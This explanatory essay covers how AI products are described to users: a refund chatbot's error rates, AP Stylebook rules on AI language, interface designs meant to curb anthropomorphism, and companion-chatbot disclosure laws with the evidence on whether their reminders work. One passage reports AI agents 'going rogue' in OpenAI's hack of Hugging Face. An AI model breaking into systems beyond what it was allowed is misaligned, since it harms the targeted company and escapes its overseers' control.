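The program agrees with the employees in 870 + 90 = 960 cases, so the shop could truthfully advertise 96% accuracy. A program that paid everyone would be 90% accurate. The program refuses 30 + 90 = 120 requests, and 30 of those refusals, or 25%, are wrong. A customer who has just been refused needs to know the 25% figure, because an error rate that high makes a review worth requesting.

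Specific descriptions also have drawbacks. They are long, and few people read long descriptions. They go out of date whenever the company changes the model, and some of the details are trade secrets.

### One sentence in three versions

Suppose the shop advertises, "Our AI agent understands your problem and decides on your refund in seconds." The shop could rewrite this sentence in at least three ways.

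With Bender and Inie's vocabulary, the sentence might become: "We use a probabilistic, unverified software manipulator to turn your text input into a refund outcome in seconds."

A specific description might read: "Our refund program uses a language model to match your message with your order. It can pay up to €50 without an employee checking. In our last test, a quarter of its refusals were wrong. We are responsible for its mistakes, and an employee will review any refusal if you ask."

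The shop could also keep the familiar words and state their limits: "Our AI agent understands most refund requests and can pay up to €50 by itself. It makes mistakes, so if it turns you down, ask us and a person will check."

| Version | Capability | Autonomy | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Seems able to handle any problem | Seems to need no approval, with no limit given | Seems to lie with the agent |
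| Substitute words | Unclear, apart from speed | Unclear | The shop uses the software, so probably the shop |
| Specific description | One task, with a failure rate | Up to €50 without a check | The shop, explicitly |
| Familiar words with limits | Most requests, with some mistakes | Up to €50 without a check | A person at the shop will correct mistakes |

The version with substitute words does the most to avoid suggesting a mind, but it is the least useful to customers, who may not even recognise that it describes a chat window. The specific description is best for anyone who reads all of it, and a consumer organisation or a regulator would certainly want it. For most customers, the familiar version is probably the best of the three. It still uses the word "understands", so some may credit the program with more than sorting requests, but they learn about the limit and the right to a review,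 the two things they can act on.

Experiments give some support for stating limits. When Pauketat and colleagues told people plainly that an autonomous machine couldn't feel, most seem to have accepted it. But many owners of partly automated cars were comfortable treating them as self-driving despite the warnings, so people may stop heeding a stated limit once a product has worked well for a few months. A researcher could compare the three versions cheaply by asking readers what the program may do alone, whom they would hold responsible, and what they would do after a refusal.

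### Rules for journalists

Many American newsrooms follow the stylebook of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, so its rules affect how millions of people read about AI. AP first added AI guidance in 2023. In *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*, Meir announced ten new terms and advice against attributing human traits to AI systems or using gendered pronouns for them.

The entries in Associated Press' *AI* show how hard it is to avoid human-like language about AI. AP advises journalists not to use such language about ChatGPT, but a few lines later mentions efforts to understand "how it settles on its responses" and "how it reaches conclusions". The inconsistency is minor, since most readers will take these phrases to mean how the program produces its output, but it suggests that a strict ban would be impractical. AP's guidance on "hallucination" is more workable because it lets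 journalists use the word if they explain that the technology produces false or illogical information.

AP took the same approach to AI agents in May 2026. In its new edition, AP describes them as systems designed to act autonomously for a person or institution, and tells journalists who use the term to explain what the technology is doing in that case (Roush (2026), in *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*). A reporter who follows this guidance has to find out, for example, whether an "agent" books flights or only recommends them.

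That September, AP put it more bluntly on social media, posting that AI systems "do not think, feel, want or understand". *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) reports that people at three AI companies objected. Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a stylebook should make confident metaphysical claims. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that an AP film review had described the robot Optimus Prime as mourning and loving, and that people often use mental words without meaning them literally. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that AIs "clearly think and understand", and that any definition of thinking is flawed if it excludes systems that can solve Millennium Problems, which are famous mathematical problems.

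All three work for companies that benefit from the idea of thinking machines, but their objections have some merit. AP's sentence treats four different verbs alike. Ball's argument is about competence, and is reasonable for "think" and "understand" if these words describe what a system can work out. It doesn't support "feel" because, as Freire and colleagues stress, a system can be competent without having any experiences. By grouping the verbs, AP may lead readers who know how much mathematics these systems can do to reject the whole sentence, including the caution about feelings, which most of them need more. Even that caution is too confident, given how little experts agree about consciousness. "There is no good evidence that they feel anything" would be easier to defend.

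AP's advice on what to report is better than its ban. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* quotes AP telling journalists to explain what a system does, how well it performs, who built it and whom it could affect. The column, by Anika Collier Navaroli, is about headlines on agents "going rogue" that followed OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. Navaroli compares the agents to a child in her family who worked out a hotel's Wi-Fi password. The comparison makes "rogue" seem silly, but it also makes the break-in seem minor and still likens the agents to a person, and a clever one. A report that answered AP's four questions would serve readers better than either the word "rogue" or the comparison with a child.

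### Changing the interface

People spend more time looking at a chatbot's screen than reading about the chatbot. In *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, Cheng and Murthy (2026) attribute much of the impression that chatbots are humanlike to chat windows copied from messaging apps, with turn-taking, blinking dots and greetings such as ChatGPT's "Where should we begin?" When they looked at Claude's opening screen in January 2026, the note that Claude is an AI and can make mistakes was in the smallest type on the page.

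They propose two opposite alternatives to this design. The first is to make the machinery visible. An interface could picture the model as a fire or a generator and show the energy it uses, or picture it as a data centre and show what it has inferred about the user, as an existing prototype called TalkTuner does. The second is to exaggerate the human features until they become uncomfortable. For this they draw on Bertolt Brecht's theatre, which tried to stop audiences from losing themselves in the story, and on Eyecam, a webcam shaped like a blinking, flesh-covered eye. They imagine a chatbot as an employee who claps loudly after everything the user types, which would make its flattery hard to miss.

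The proposals differ a lot in what they would teach. A display of the model's guesses about you is useful because you can see, for example, that it has taken you for a beginner, and correct it. A flame correctly shows that computing uses energy, but it doesn't help you judge whether an answer is right. A robotic parrot that sits on the user's shoulder, which So and colleagues also admire, is meant to show that language models imitate without understanding. Someone who believed that would underestimate what current models can do.

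The paper proposes designs that its authors haven't tested on users. They expect people to object that the designs add friction, and they answer that some friction helps, citing research in which people relied on AI less blindly when shown several different answers. Showing several answers requires no metaphor, so a company could do it and keep the chat window. Companies have little reason to adopt the clapping employee design, since users would leave for a rival with a more pleasant interface.

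### Disclosure laws

Governments can require notices that companies wouldn't choose to give. New York was the first American state to require safeguards for AI companions, according to Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws*, and California followed two months later. The notice rules are in the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) and the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the text of SB 243. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act covers any AI system that interacts directly with people.

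| Law | What users must learn, and when | Start date | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | That they are not communicating with a human, at the start (once a day is enough) and every three hours of continued use | 5 November 2025 | State attorney general |
| California | That the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person would be misled. Users known to be minors must always learn that it is AI, with a reminder every three hours to take a break | 1 January 2026 | Lawsuits by people whom a violation has injured |
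| European Union | That they are interacting with an AI system, by the first interaction, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 | National authorities |

New York can seek up to $15,000 a day in penalties, according to Mitrani in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. In California, an injured person can claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more. Both states also require companies to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, which may well matter more than the notices.

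China's internet regulator went further in its December 2025 draft rules for "human-like interactive services". Besides a basic notice, the draft required extra reminders when a user shows signs of dependence and a prompt to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

The American laws don't cover every chatbot. California exempts bots that companies use only for customer service, so the shop would not have to label its refund program under SB 243. The state's rule for adults is also vague. Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law* (2025) points out that the law doesn't explain how to apply the reasonable-person test, and suggests that companies may want to give the notice anyway because users can sue. Most adults who download an app marketed as an AI companion know that it isn't a person, so the law, read literally, may not require a notice for them, while New York's rule applies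 whether or not anyone is confused.

California soon considered stricter measures. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) describes a bill that would require companies to keep sexually explicit material from minors, whereas SB 243 requires only reasonable measures to do so. Industry groups objected that nobody had yet seen how SB 243 worked in practice, a fair objection because the law was only 12 days old at the time of the hearing. In September 2026 the governor signed more bills to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Unlike notices, session limits don't depend on teenagers paying attention to them.

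### Do the reminders help?

Disclosure can have a large effect on people who would otherwise mistake a chatbot for a person. In a 2019 field experiment by Xueming Luo and colleagues, more than 6,200 customers of a financial company received a sales call from either a salesperson or a voice chatbot. Customers who didn't know the caller was a chatbot bought about as often as those who spoke to skilled salespeople. When the chatbot disclosed what it was at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%. People have a right to know what they are talking to, but the accurate disclosure also led customers to underrate the software's abilities, because they found the same chatbot less knowledgeable when they knew what it was.

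Users of companion chatbots, by contrast, usually know already that they are talking to an AI. Alex Bores, a New York lawmaker, defended his state's reminders by telling reporters that even people who know this begin to respond to the AI as they would to a person, and that an interruption can stop an attachment from forming (Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*). This theory is plausible, but the reminder on the site that Sewell Setzer used didn't prevent his attachment.

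Reminders could also do harm. In an experiment that Yidan Yin and colleagues published in 2024, AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but the effect weakened when recipients learned that an AI had written the message. A lonely person who gets some comfort from a chatbot might lose part of it with each reminder. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026 that compulsory reminders may distress isolated users, and that some people confide in chatbots because they aren't human and won't judge them. For those users, a reminder may encourage more disclosure. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo based their argument on related research and did not test the reminders.

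The three-hour interval also looks too long for ordinary use. Even the heaviest user in Fang and colleagues' trial averaged under half an hour a day, so a three-hour reminder would rarely if ever have appeared. Lawmakers had devoted companion users in mind, who may talk for much longer, but their attachment may be well established by the time they reach three hours. New York's daily notice would reach many more people, but they would probably learn to dismiss it without reading it.

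The notices also state only that the chatbot isn't human, which nearly every user believes, and don't address whether it has feelings. Blake Lemoine could have agreed with New York's notice, since he thought that LaMDA was a sentient machine. To address the more common confusion, a notice might say that the chatbot's statements about its feelings are not evidence that it has any. Companies could test such a notice now, even in New York, by adding it to the required one for a random half of their adult users and comparing how lonely and dependent the two groups are a few months later.
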